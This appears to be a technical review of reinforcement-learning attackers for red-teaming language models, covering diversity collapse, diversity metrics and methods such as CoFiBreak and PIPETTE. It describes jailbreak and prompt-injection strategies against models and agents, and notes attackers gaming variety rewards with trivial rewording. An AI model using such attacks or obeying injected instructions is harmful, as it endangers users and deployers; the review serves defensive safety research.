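$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

An attacker might have three families of attack. Before training, 90% of its attacks belong to family A, 9% to B and 1% to C. Attacks from A succeed 20% of the time, those from B 60% and those from C 70%. Each success earns a reward of 1.

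| Penalty weight | Family A | Family B | Family C | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 24% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 86% | 13% | 2% | 26% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 12% | 67% | 20% | 57% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.2% | 55% | 45% | 64% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | about 0% | 6% | 94% | 69% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, B is still more common than C because it started out nine times as common, and the difference in reward multiplies C's share relative to B's by only $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$. At $\beta = 0.02$, the same difference multiplies it by $e^{0.1/0.02} \approx 148$. Between those two rows, the success rate rises by 12 percentage points and family A almost disappears. A tester who reads the attacker's output is therefore unlikely to learn that the victim still fails against A one time in five.

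*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty every option that starts with a non-zero probability keeps one, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the remaining probability can be negligible, as it is here, where family A's share at $\beta = 0.02$ is about one in a billion. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that equally good attacks keep their initial proportions, so the penalty also can't add variety.

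A larger $\beta$ preserves more variety, but how much it hurts performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested a weight of 0.3 on a small language model. On one task, PantryPlan, the model stayed as varied as before training and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than with the paper's own method. On another, MathIR, it solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the paper's method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that the penalty helps a model that is already capable and holds back a weak one. An attacker that rarely succeeds before training would count as weak.

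### Why training can narrow faster than the formula implies

The formula describes a policy that has taken every attack into account, but a real attacker learns from small samples. If it writes 16 attacks per group, family C appears in only about 15% of groups at first. In the other 85%, training can't reinforce C, while successes from B make B more common.

GRPO adds to this effect in two ways. First, it scores each attack only by its reward, regardless of how many others in the group are like it. Suppose 8 of 16 attacks succeed, seven with one trick and one with another. Every success gets an advantage of +1, so the common trick gets seven times as much reinforcement in total. Second, GRPO usually divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. This at least doubles every difference in reward, which has roughly the same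 effect as halving $\beta$. In the example with family A, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 would act more like 0.05, and family A's share would be 0.2% instead of 12%.

A third cause is that a neural network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a small $\beta$ then favours narrow policies. For instance, one policy might use many attacks, succeed 95% of the time and have a KL divergence of 1 from the initial model, while another repeats one attack, succeeds 99% of the time and has a divergence of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the varied policy scores 0.85 and the narrow one 0.49. With $\beta = 0.005$, the narrow policy scores higher, at 0.965 against 0.945.

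The attacker may even settle on an attack that doesn't work. In their experiment with GPT-2, Casper and colleagues also trained an attacker without the bonus for variety. Its prompts were almost entirely the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text. With the bonus, 31% of the victim's outputs were toxic.

### When one attack is enough

Repetition matters little to someone who only wants to beat KataGo, because one reliable way to win shows that the program is exploitable, and dropping weaker attacks raises the win rate. Repetition became a problem in Go when researchers tried to repair the program, because the attackers kept producing versions of the same ring attack.

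Testers of language models usually want a list of failures, and a repetitive attacker gives them a short one. The "invisible" questions that Perez and colleagues' attacker settled on revealed little beyond one weakness. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, describe the problem as an overestimate of robustness. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the victim survives the best attacker restricted to class $c$ of techniques. If a test covers only some classes, $S$, out of all classes, $C$, then

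$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

The two sides are equal only if the test includes a class in which the victim is weakest. Damianakis and Psounis cite figures from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, which disguises where a piece of text came from, the model survived in only 36%. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently hadn't explored it thoroughly.

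Different victims also have different weaknesses. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labelled successful jailbreaks by strategy and found that fictional framing was the most common against GPT-5-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses against each victim.

A narrow set of attacks can also be poor training data for the victim. In a study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added a trained attacker's attacks, which clustered on two templates, to a victim's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

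### Three training runs

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) set out to reproduce a result reported for AdvGRPO, in which the attacker's output became less varied during training. It used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and a small Phi-4-mini defender. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker got a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with a very light KL penalty ($\beta = 0.005$).

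After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that weren't in its training data. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Tava then calculated the average distance $d_b$ between the attacks for each request $b$, and compared it with the distance for the untrained attacker:

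$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Attack diversity retention (ADR) is 1 when the attacks are as spread out as before training. Tava set 0.75 in advance as the threshold for a reduction.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
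| First-attempt success, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Hypothetical framing, share of successes at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Tava measured success against the original defender, so the higher rates don't depend on how the defender changed during training. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second in run 2, so a tester who checked only at those points would have concluded that training increases variety.

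The bottom row of the table uses automatic labels that sort successful attacks into seven families. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes. By the end of training, it dominated run 1, while four families each still accounted for at least 17% of successes in run 3. The two runs had the same ADR, so ADR doesn't show whether an attacker relies on one strategy or several.

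Part of the decline may come from attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training, and in two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three confidence intervals lay below 1, so some loss of variety remains, but all three extended above the 0.75 threshold.

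The study has one author and uses fairly small open models, and its attacks are single messages. Tava decided to stop, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold. This makes the confidence intervals too optimistic, particularly since ADR sometimes recovered, as when run 1 rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The study had no comparison run with a frozen defender, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the defender's learning.

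### Counting words, distances and techniques

Self-BLEU, an older measure of variety, counts the short runs of words that each text shares with the others. It detects when an attacker repeats its wording but misses paraphrases. "What would you do if you were invisible?" and "Suppose nobody could see you. How might the day go?" mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "you". An attacker can also appear more varied on such measures by making trivial changes, such as different capitalisation or an irrelevant opening.

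Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they mostly reflect what an attack asks for. Song and colleagues had a language model combine 50 harmful requests with strategies from two published collections, then measured the similarity of the resulting prompts with two encoders. In one of the four comparisons, prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35, and the other three comparisons showed the same pattern. An attacker that uses one template for a hundred different requests can therefore seem varied when measured with embeddings.

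Comparing only attacks on the same request, as Tava did, avoids much of this problem, but it can't show whether the attacker uses the same few tricks for every request. Song and colleagues prefer to remove the topic from the embeddings with a linear transformation, after which no linear classifier can identify which request a prompt was for. On the benchmark AdvBench, for example, this correction lowered the score for variety across requests of an attacker called ADV-LLM from 0.305 to 0.004. The embeddings may still contain some information about the topic that a linear method doesn't remove.

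To measure strategy coverage, the tester labels each successful attack using a fixed list of strategies and counts how many of the strategies appear at least once. This requires no distance measure. An attacker with more successes has more chances to add to the count, so Song and colleagues compare attackers at equal numbers of successes. Ecologists use the same method to compare species counts from samples of different sizes.

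Damianakis and Psounis do this for prompt injections, with a list of 34 techniques in six classes. Their system, AutoPI, needs no training and instead prompts a language model to try each technique in turn and rework the attempts that fail. They compared it with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the victim. Of the four attackers, only Climbing the Hill is trained by reinforcement learning.

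| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered | Techniques per 98 successes | Distance between technique sets | Effective number of attacks per 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three of four suites) | 21 | 18.9 | 0.45 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 87.4% | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 | 5.9 |

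Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim to authority. Coverage doesn't measure this repetition, because a technique counts once whether it appears in one success or in hundreds. If 80 of an attacker's 100 successes use one technique and the other 20 each use a different technique, it covers 21 techniques, the same as an attacker that uses all 21 about equally often.

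The distance between technique sets does separate these two cases. If two attacks use the sets of techniques $A$ and $B$, their Jaccard distance is

$$J(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Its average over all pairs of successes would be 0.36 for the lopsided attacker and 0.96 for the even one.

The number of techniques per attack distorts both measures, in opposite directions. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, PIMiner's injections had an average of 5.2 technique labels each, and AutoPI's had 1.6. PIMiner therefore covered more techniques in samples of eight successes (16.9 compared with 8.8). But AutoPI had the larger average distance (0.90 compared with 0.75), partly because short lists of techniques overlap less.

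Any count of techniques also favors AutoPI, because it searches the same list that the researchers use for scoring. As a check, they calculated the Vendi score (the table's last column), which uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of distinct attacks. It ranges from 1, if all the attacks are identical, to 98, if they have nothing in common. Before calculating it, they replaced the attacks' goals with placeholders so that the topic would matter less. AutoPI and PIMiner tied with one encoder, and PIMiner led clearly with another, so this check doesn't confirm AutoPI's lead.

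The labels contain errors too. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each injection, and a technique counted if at least two calls agreed. About 11% of the detailed labels from a single call were wrong, and a single call missed about 13% of the labels it should have found, judged against a reference in which one author settled disputed cases. Labelling from a fixed list also misses any technique not on the list, although finding unfamiliar attacks is one of the main reasons to train an attacker.

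## Methods that keep the attacks varied

A KL penalty preserves variety only by holding the attacker close to its initial model. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes attacks much less successful if the initial model is bad at red teaming. The penalty also gives the attacker no reason to look for anything new. Researchers have since tried rewarding novelty, changing what the attacker learns to sample, storing attacks by type, and varying the goals.

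### Rewarding new attacks

Hong and colleagues' method, curiosity-driven red teaming, adds two kinds of reward to the usual objective. If $y$ is the victim's reply to the attack $x$, the attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for texts the attacker was unlikely to write. The $B_i$ are novelty rewards that compare the attack with everything the attacker has written so far in training. One uses Self-BLEU to penalise runs of words shared with earlier texts, and the other uses embeddings to penalise similar content.

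The entropy bonus loosens the initial model's hold. Without the novelty rewards, the derivation used for the KL penalty gives a best policy of

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\; e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

If $\beta = \lambda_E$, the first exponent is one half. An attack that the initial model writes 100 times less often than an equally successful one is then only 10 times rarer under this policy. But the policy can still produce the same attacks indefinitely. The novelty rewards discourage this, because each use of an attack lowers the reward for using it again.

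They also make learning harder, because the reward for a text now depends on the attacker's whole history, which isn't part of the state.

Hong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to attack another copy of GPT-2 by adding a few words to the start of a film review. The curiosity-driven attacker got toxic continuations about as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attacks were much more varied. It was also more successful against models trained to follow instructions, including the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, so exploration can make attacks more effective as well as more varied. The experiments also tested Casper and colleagues' variety bonus, which rewards differences among the victim's replies. It did little to vary the attacks, because an attacker can get varied replies while reusing old attacks.

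Two features of the evaluation favour the method. It measures variety with Self-BLEU and embeddings, the same kinds of measure used to reward the attacker. It also counts every attack written during training, so an attacker that moves from one trick to the next scores well even if it ends up using only one. Counting this way suits a tester who wants a list of failures, but it is less suitable for one who wants to reuse the trained attacker.

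*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the embedding reward stops working as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 attacks and finds a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. After 100 repetitions, the new attack's average similarity to the history is only about 0.11, so it still looks new. DiveR-CT compares each attack only with its nearest neighbours in the history. If it uses ten neighbours, ten repetitions raise the average similarity to 1.

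DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the attacker for ever higher scores from the judge. Zhao and colleagues argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, particularly as the classifier makes mistakes. They set a required average score $d$ and let the attacker maximise variety subject to that constraint. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[N(x) + \lambda\,\big(u(y) - d\big)\right]$$

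Here $N(x)$ combines the rewards for variety with the KL penalty, and $u(y)$ is the judge's score for the victim's reply. While the average score is below $d$, the weight $\lambda$ rises and training puts more emphasis on successful attacks. Once the average exceeds $d$, $\lambda$ falls and training puts more emphasis on variety. A second constraint of the same kind limits gibberish.

DiveR-CT produced more varied attacks than curiosity-driven red teaming at similar success rates. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the older method's success rate fell drastically because its weights were fixed, while DiveR-CT could adjust. But DiveR-CT's constraint applies only to the average score, so an attacker can meet a threshold of 0.5 with half its attacks scoring 1 and the other half 0. The tester also chooses the threshold, so the resulting success rate is a poor measure of how weak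 the victim is.

Adding a reward for variety can also make training fail. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that such a reward sometimes produced an attacker with more varied successes and a higher success rate on unfamiliar goals, but in other cases training collapsed and left a very poor attacker. Training may collapse because the reward for variety competes with the reward for success, and a weight that suits one run may be too large for another.

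### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give the attacker a different objective. They train it as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often. The reward is

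$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x, y)\right]\right) \cdot \pi_0(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor depends on how toxic a classifier finds the victim's replies, and the second on how natural the attack looks to the initial model. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the same distribution that a KL penalty produces if the reward is the average log of the toxicity probability. So the ideal attacker need not differ from one trained with a KL penalty. What differs is the training, which minimises

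$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $Z$ is a learned constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The loss is zero when the attack has exactly the right probability, and it is positive when the attack is either too rare or too common. Suppose two equally good attacks each have a target of 15%, but the attacker uses them 20% and 10% of the time. This loss pushes the first down and the second up, whereas training on expected reward would widen the gap.

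The loss also works on texts the current attacker would hardly ever write. About half the time, Lee and colleagues train on attacks stored from earlier in the run, so a rare success can keep influencing the attacker long after it appeared. The rest of the time, they sample new attacks, sometimes with extra randomness.

Choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is difficult. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two grammatical prompts had nearly the same toxicity score, but the logarithms of their naturalness factors were −83 and −26. Because the reward multiplies the two factors, the attacker would almost never write the first prompt. Giving toxicity more weight would make that prompt more likely, but it would do the same for strange texts that exploit the classifier's errors. The balance is harder to find when the victim has strong safety training because fewer attacks work.

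Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage. They collect the first-stage attacks that pass minimum thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then go back to the initial model and train it to imitate all these attacks equally. This smoothing takes less than 5% of total training time. Like DiveR-CT's constraint, it ignores differences in score among attacks that are good enough.

Lee and colleagues tested the method against five victim models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its attacks were more varied and more effective than those of the methods they compared it with, including curiosity-driven red teaming. Many also worked on models the attacker hadn't trained against. A victim trained to refuse these attacks also resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods.

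Zhao and colleagues object that the method needs successful attacks to start from, and note that Lee and colleagues started with a dataset of 3,003 toxic prompts. Sampling in proportion to reward preserves the kinds of attack the attacker has found but doesn't directly reward it for finding new kinds. The smoothing stage can't make up for this because it trains only on attacks collected in the first stage.

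### Filling a grid

Evolutionary search can preserve variety by reserving a place for each kind of attack. The MAP-Elites method divides possible attacks into a grid and keeps the best one found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored attack, changes it slightly, and assigns the new version to a cell, where it replaces the current attack if it is better. A moderately good attack of a rare kind survives because it doesn't compete with stronger attacks in other cells.

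Samvelyan and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to test TiZero, a program that controls a whole team in simulated football. Their system, MADRID, searched for match situations that TiZero handled badly. It scored each one by regret, meaning how much better another policy did from the same starting point. A hopeless position scored zero because no policy could have done better there. This solves the problem that made exploitability hard to judge in the robot games, at least when the tester has a good enough policy for comparison.

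In Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues applied the grid and search from the football work to language models. One axis of the grid is the kind of harm and the other is the style of attack. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, and a judge decides whether the new prompt should replace the one already there. The football work used regret to make that choice.

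Rainbow Teaming doesn't train an attacker, so it has no policy that could collapse. But people have to decide in advance what counts as a different attack, and an attack that differs in a way the axes don't capture has no cell of its own. Beutel and colleagues note that making these decisions takes more manual work than their own method. Zhao and colleagues add that Rainbow Teaming needs instructions for the rewriting model and the judge, and human-written attacks to start from.

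*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more recent grid search to prompt injections. The search hijacked the undefended model GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of 40 test tasks. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which develops only its highest-scoring attempts, hijacked it in 20 with about the same number of attempts allowed. The two searches also differ in other ways, so the grid may not fully explain the gap. Both can take about 250 attempts per task, which He and colleagues consider too many for producing thousands of attacks to train a victim on. A trained attacker takes less compute to use at that scale.

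### Separating the goal from the attack

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI get much of their variety from a long list of attack goals made before the attacker starts writing. They ask a language model to list things an attack might try to achieve, or to extract such goals from an existing collection of human attacks. The goals have to differ from one another but don't have to come with successful attacks, so a model can produce them easily without special training.

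Each goal has its own judge. If the goal is to make an assistant urge the user to exercise, a language model checks whether the reply does so, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes". For jailbreaks, the reward is the average of this probability and the score from a general moderation model. A harmful reply on the wrong topic that scores 0.1 for the goal and 0.9 for moderation still earns 0.5, compared with 0.9 if both scores are 0.9. The attacker also receives an example attack for each goal and a reward for staying fairly close to it. Because the examples differ, this reward encourages the attacks to differ too.

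Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker had often learned only a small set of tactics, which it used for many goals, even though the resulting attacks were varied by the usual measures. They then let it make several attempts at each goal while seeing its earlier ones, and rewarded each attempt for both succeeding and differing from those before it. The measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, so changing the subject doesn't increase the reward.

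Showing the attacker its earlier attempts also removes the difficulty that curiosity-driven red teaming created. The history is now part of the state, so the attacker can learn what to try after a particular series of attempts. But the reward covers only one series at a time, so an attacker could use the same five tactics in the same order for every goal without losing reward.

Beutel and colleagues report considerably more varied attacks than earlier methods, including that of Hong and colleagues, with high success rates on both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. The NVIDIA researchers also vary the attacker's instructions, which combine a specific example of the goal with a suggested way to disguise the request. Their trained attackers tended to follow these suggestions, but the successful attacks were still slightly less varied on average than those of the untrained model, so varied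 instructions didn't fully offset the loss of variety from training.

### Rewarding new strategies

With CoFiBreak, Song and colleagues reward the attacker separately for varying its strategies and for varying how it carries them out. The attacker writes several multi-message attacks on the same request, and a language model labels the strategies in every message from a fixed list. Let $p_{i,k}$ be strategy $k$'s share of the labels in attack $i$, and let $\bar p_k$ be its average share across the group. The strategy reward is

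$$-\sum_k p_{i,k} \log \bar p_k \;+\; \alpha \sum_k p_{i,k} \log p_{i,k}$$

The first part is large when an attack uses strategies that the rest of the group neglects. The second part, weighted by $\alpha = 0.3$, penalizes an attack for spreading over many strategies. For example, if a group uses strategy A 80% of the time and strategy B 20%, an attack that uses only A scores 0.22, one that uses only B scores 1.61, and one that uses both equally scores 0.71.

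An attacker could earn this reward while reusing the same persona and output format each time. CoFiBreak therefore also embeds the attacks, removes the topic from the embeddings, and rewards each attack for its distance from the closest other attack in its group. It adds a similar reward based on the attack's nearest neighbours among attacks from earlier in training.

Only attacks that pass a minimum score for effectiveness can earn these rewards. Song and colleagues tested what happens without this threshold, and without other parts of the method, on 30 harmful requests:

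| Version | Success on first attempt | Success within five attempts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| Without the strategy reward | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| Without the distance rewards | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Without removing the topic | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| Threshold lowered to zero | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

Lowering the threshold gives the most variety, but the attacker then earns variety rewards for attacks that barely work. In the five-attempt column, each request accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Song and colleagues also changed the weight of all the variety rewards together. Within five attempts, the attacker succeeded on every request at about a third of the normal weight and on 73.3% at about twice the normal weight.

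SEMA is a useful comparison because CoFiBreak uses SEMA's reward for effectiveness and trains on the same requests against the same victim. On AdvBench, both attackers succeeded on nearly every request within ten attempts, but CoFiBreak's variety score was twice as high. Against three newer victims, CoFiBreak also used 1.6 to 2 times as many strategies as SEMA in the same number of successful attacks. Song and colleagues counted the strategies with a different list from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that CoFiBreak had merely learned to produce attacks that fit the training labels.

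The effect on unfamiliar victims was mixed. Against Claude Opus 4.6, success on AdvBench within ten attempts rose from 24.4% for SEMA to 71.0% for CoFiBreak. Against GPT-5-mini it fell from 26.9% to 20.0%, although CoFiBreak did better against the same model on HarmBench. Song and colleagues acknowledge the fixed list as a limitation, because the strategy reward can't detect strategies outside it.

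### Whether varied attacks make better training data

He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker also helps the developer repair the victim more. They used GRPO to train two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to write indirect prompt injections against AI agents. The agents had 560 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, each pairing a user's request with something an injection should make the agent do instead. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once during training on 68.75% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections in total, compared with 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

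He and colleagues then trained copies of the victim to resist one attacker's injections or the other's. In supervised training, the victim learned to act as it would have without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. They repeated everything with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the attackers' success rates were closer. PISmith broke 27.32% of tasks and RL-Hammer broke 25.18%.

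The final test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attacks that hadn't appeared in training: a fixed set of injections, TAP and the grid search. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of these attacks hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the attacker developed by He and colleagues, which earns a reward for new strategies.

| Victim and defensive training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
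|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith was the stronger attacker, but training on its injections left the victim easier to hijack in three of the four settings. The test had only 40 tasks, though, and the difference was eight tasks in one setting and one or two in the others. The largest difference, 20 percentage points, would have a standard error of about 11 points if the tasks were a random sample. They weren't, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B.

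In the setting with the largest difference, the victim trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks. It completed 53 of 97, compared with 59 for the victim trained on PISmith's attacks and 60 for the original. An agent that completes fewer tasks may also carry out fewer injected instructions, so the results don't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training data. Still, PISmith's attacks broke twice as many tasks, and training on them brought no clear improvement in the defence.

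He and colleagues suspect that PISmith kept applying the same few strategies to more tasks, even though both it and RL-Hammer had been trained with incentives for variety. One of RL-Hammer's possible rewards compares runs of words, and another compares embeddings of whole injections. RL-Hammer's developers report that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalization and wording or adding irrelevant text at the start, without changing its strategy. PISmith uses an entropy bonus on individual tokens, which the attacker can earn just as well by paraphrasing as by trying a new idea. It also cuts the bonus once enough attacks in a group succeed, so the attacker has less incentive to explore as soon as it finds something that works.

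PIPETTE-Red tries to ignore the wording. A language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how it diverts the agent. One injection might claim that the user's task is already finished, and another might present its instruction as an item on a to-do list. The system turns the explanations into embeddings and learns a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. If the columns of $X$ are the embeddings and the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, it looks for

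$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - D\,\Gamma \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \Gamma \rVert_1$$

The first term makes combinations of basic strategies match the explanations. The second limits each combination to a few strategies, so one injection can count as a mixture of two known strategies.

When a new injection succeeds, the system finds the basic strategies that best match it, and another language model grades how fully they explain it. The system converts the grade to an explainability score between 0 and 1 and gives the injection an extra reward of one minus that score. An injection that rewords a known strategy earns almost no extra reward. A failed injection earns none, for the same reason that CoFiBreak has a threshold. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old explanations and adding new ones that the old dictionary couldn't account for well.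 Strategies that were new before the rebuild then stop earning the extra reward. Unlike CoFiBreak's fixed list, the dictionary can grow to include strategies that nobody listed in advance.

He and colleagues also compared the three attackers by building a dictionary from each one's successes and measuring how well it explained a separate set of injections. With Qwen3-4B as the victim, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell from early in training, and PIPETTE-Red's rose to about 0.60. This is consistent with RL-Hammer and PISmith having stopped finding useful strategies, but nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

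The victims trained on PIPETTE-Red's injections resisted best in all four settings, by three to six tasks. Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning still completed 58 of the 97 ordinary tasks, so a loss of ability doesn't explain its low hijack rate. But PIPETTE-Red found more injections than the other attackers and trained on twelve tasks per step, compared with their four. Its injections may have been better training data partly because they covered more situations. He and colleagues don't claim that varied strategies are the only cause.

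PIPETTE-Red also attacks only the original victim, so it can't find weaknesses that appear after the defensive training. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and note that an attacker restarted from the original model might succeed too rarely against the hardened victim to learn anything.

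## Training the attacker against models that also learn

In the experiments so far, the victim learned, if at all, only while no attacker was training against it. When both learn in the same training run, the reduction from two players to one gives a different environment after every update. If $\pi_v^{(k)}$ is the victim after its $k$-th update, the environment's rules are

$$T_k(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v^{(k)}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

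Such an environment is called non-stationary, and the attacker has to keep learning just to maintain its success rate.

A common way to limit the problem is to train the attacker and defender in turns. The defender stays frozen while the attacker trains, so the attacker has an ordinary single-agent problem until the next switch. AdvGRPO switches every ten training steps. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also tested switching after every step, which raised the attack success rate against the defender from 22.9% to 28.2% on one of four benchmarks and barely changed it on the other three. Since results on that benchmark varied by about six points between runs, the timing may not matter much.

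The attack success rate also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose it falls from 40% to 20% during training. Both sides may have improved, as in this invented example:

| | Early defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 40% | 5% |
| Late attacker | 80% | 20% |

The training log records only the 40% and the 20%. It would look the same if the defender had learned nothing and the attacker had become half as good. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to save old versions of both models and play them against each other. Wallace and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment before GPT-Red. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker hadn't lost its old skills.

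Most of the failures found this way belong to intermediate versions that nobody will release. To learn about the final model, a tester still has to freeze it and attack it again.

### Patching the victim from time to time

*Active Attacks* trains the attacker in the usual way but periodically fine-tunes the victim to resist the attacks collected so far. Those attacks then stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to search for different ones.

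The earlier example with three families of attack shows why this can help. Under a weak KL penalty, the ideal attacker nearly always used family C and almost never used family A, which worked only 20% of the time. Suppose a patch cuts C's success rate to 5%. The ideal attacker then switches almost entirely to family B, which works 60% of the time. If a second patch cuts B's success rate to 5% as well, the attacker switches to A, and the tester sees a weakness that the attacker's preference for C and B had hidden. The paper describes this progression from easy to harder attacks as a curriculum.

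A real attacker may not make the last switch, because it can't learn from attacks it no longer writes. The patch also has to work against the whole family of attacks. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to slightly different rings after it was trained against the ring attack.

The patching step can be added to existing reinforcement-learning methods. The main comparison is with GFlowNets, the approach Lee and colleagues used. The paper reports cross-attack success rates, a term that normally refers to testing one method's attacks on a victim trained to resist another's. Patching raised the rate from 0.07% to 31.28% with only 6% more computation. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400 times, a ratio that is large mainly because the starting rate was close to zero.

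### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) has a single language model play both attacker and defender. The method, Self-RedTeam, first gives the model a seed request and the attacker's role. The attacker tries to disguise the harmful requests, which make up half of the 26,000 seeds, and to make the harmless ones look suspicious. The same model then answers as the defender. It reasons before acting in each role, but neither role sees the other's reasoning.

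A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the attack is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gets a reward for a harmless answer, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker gets the opposite of both. It also gets a reward for keeping the seed's intent, which stops it from turning every request into a harmful one. Because the attacker and defender share weights but get opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, a step they found critical.

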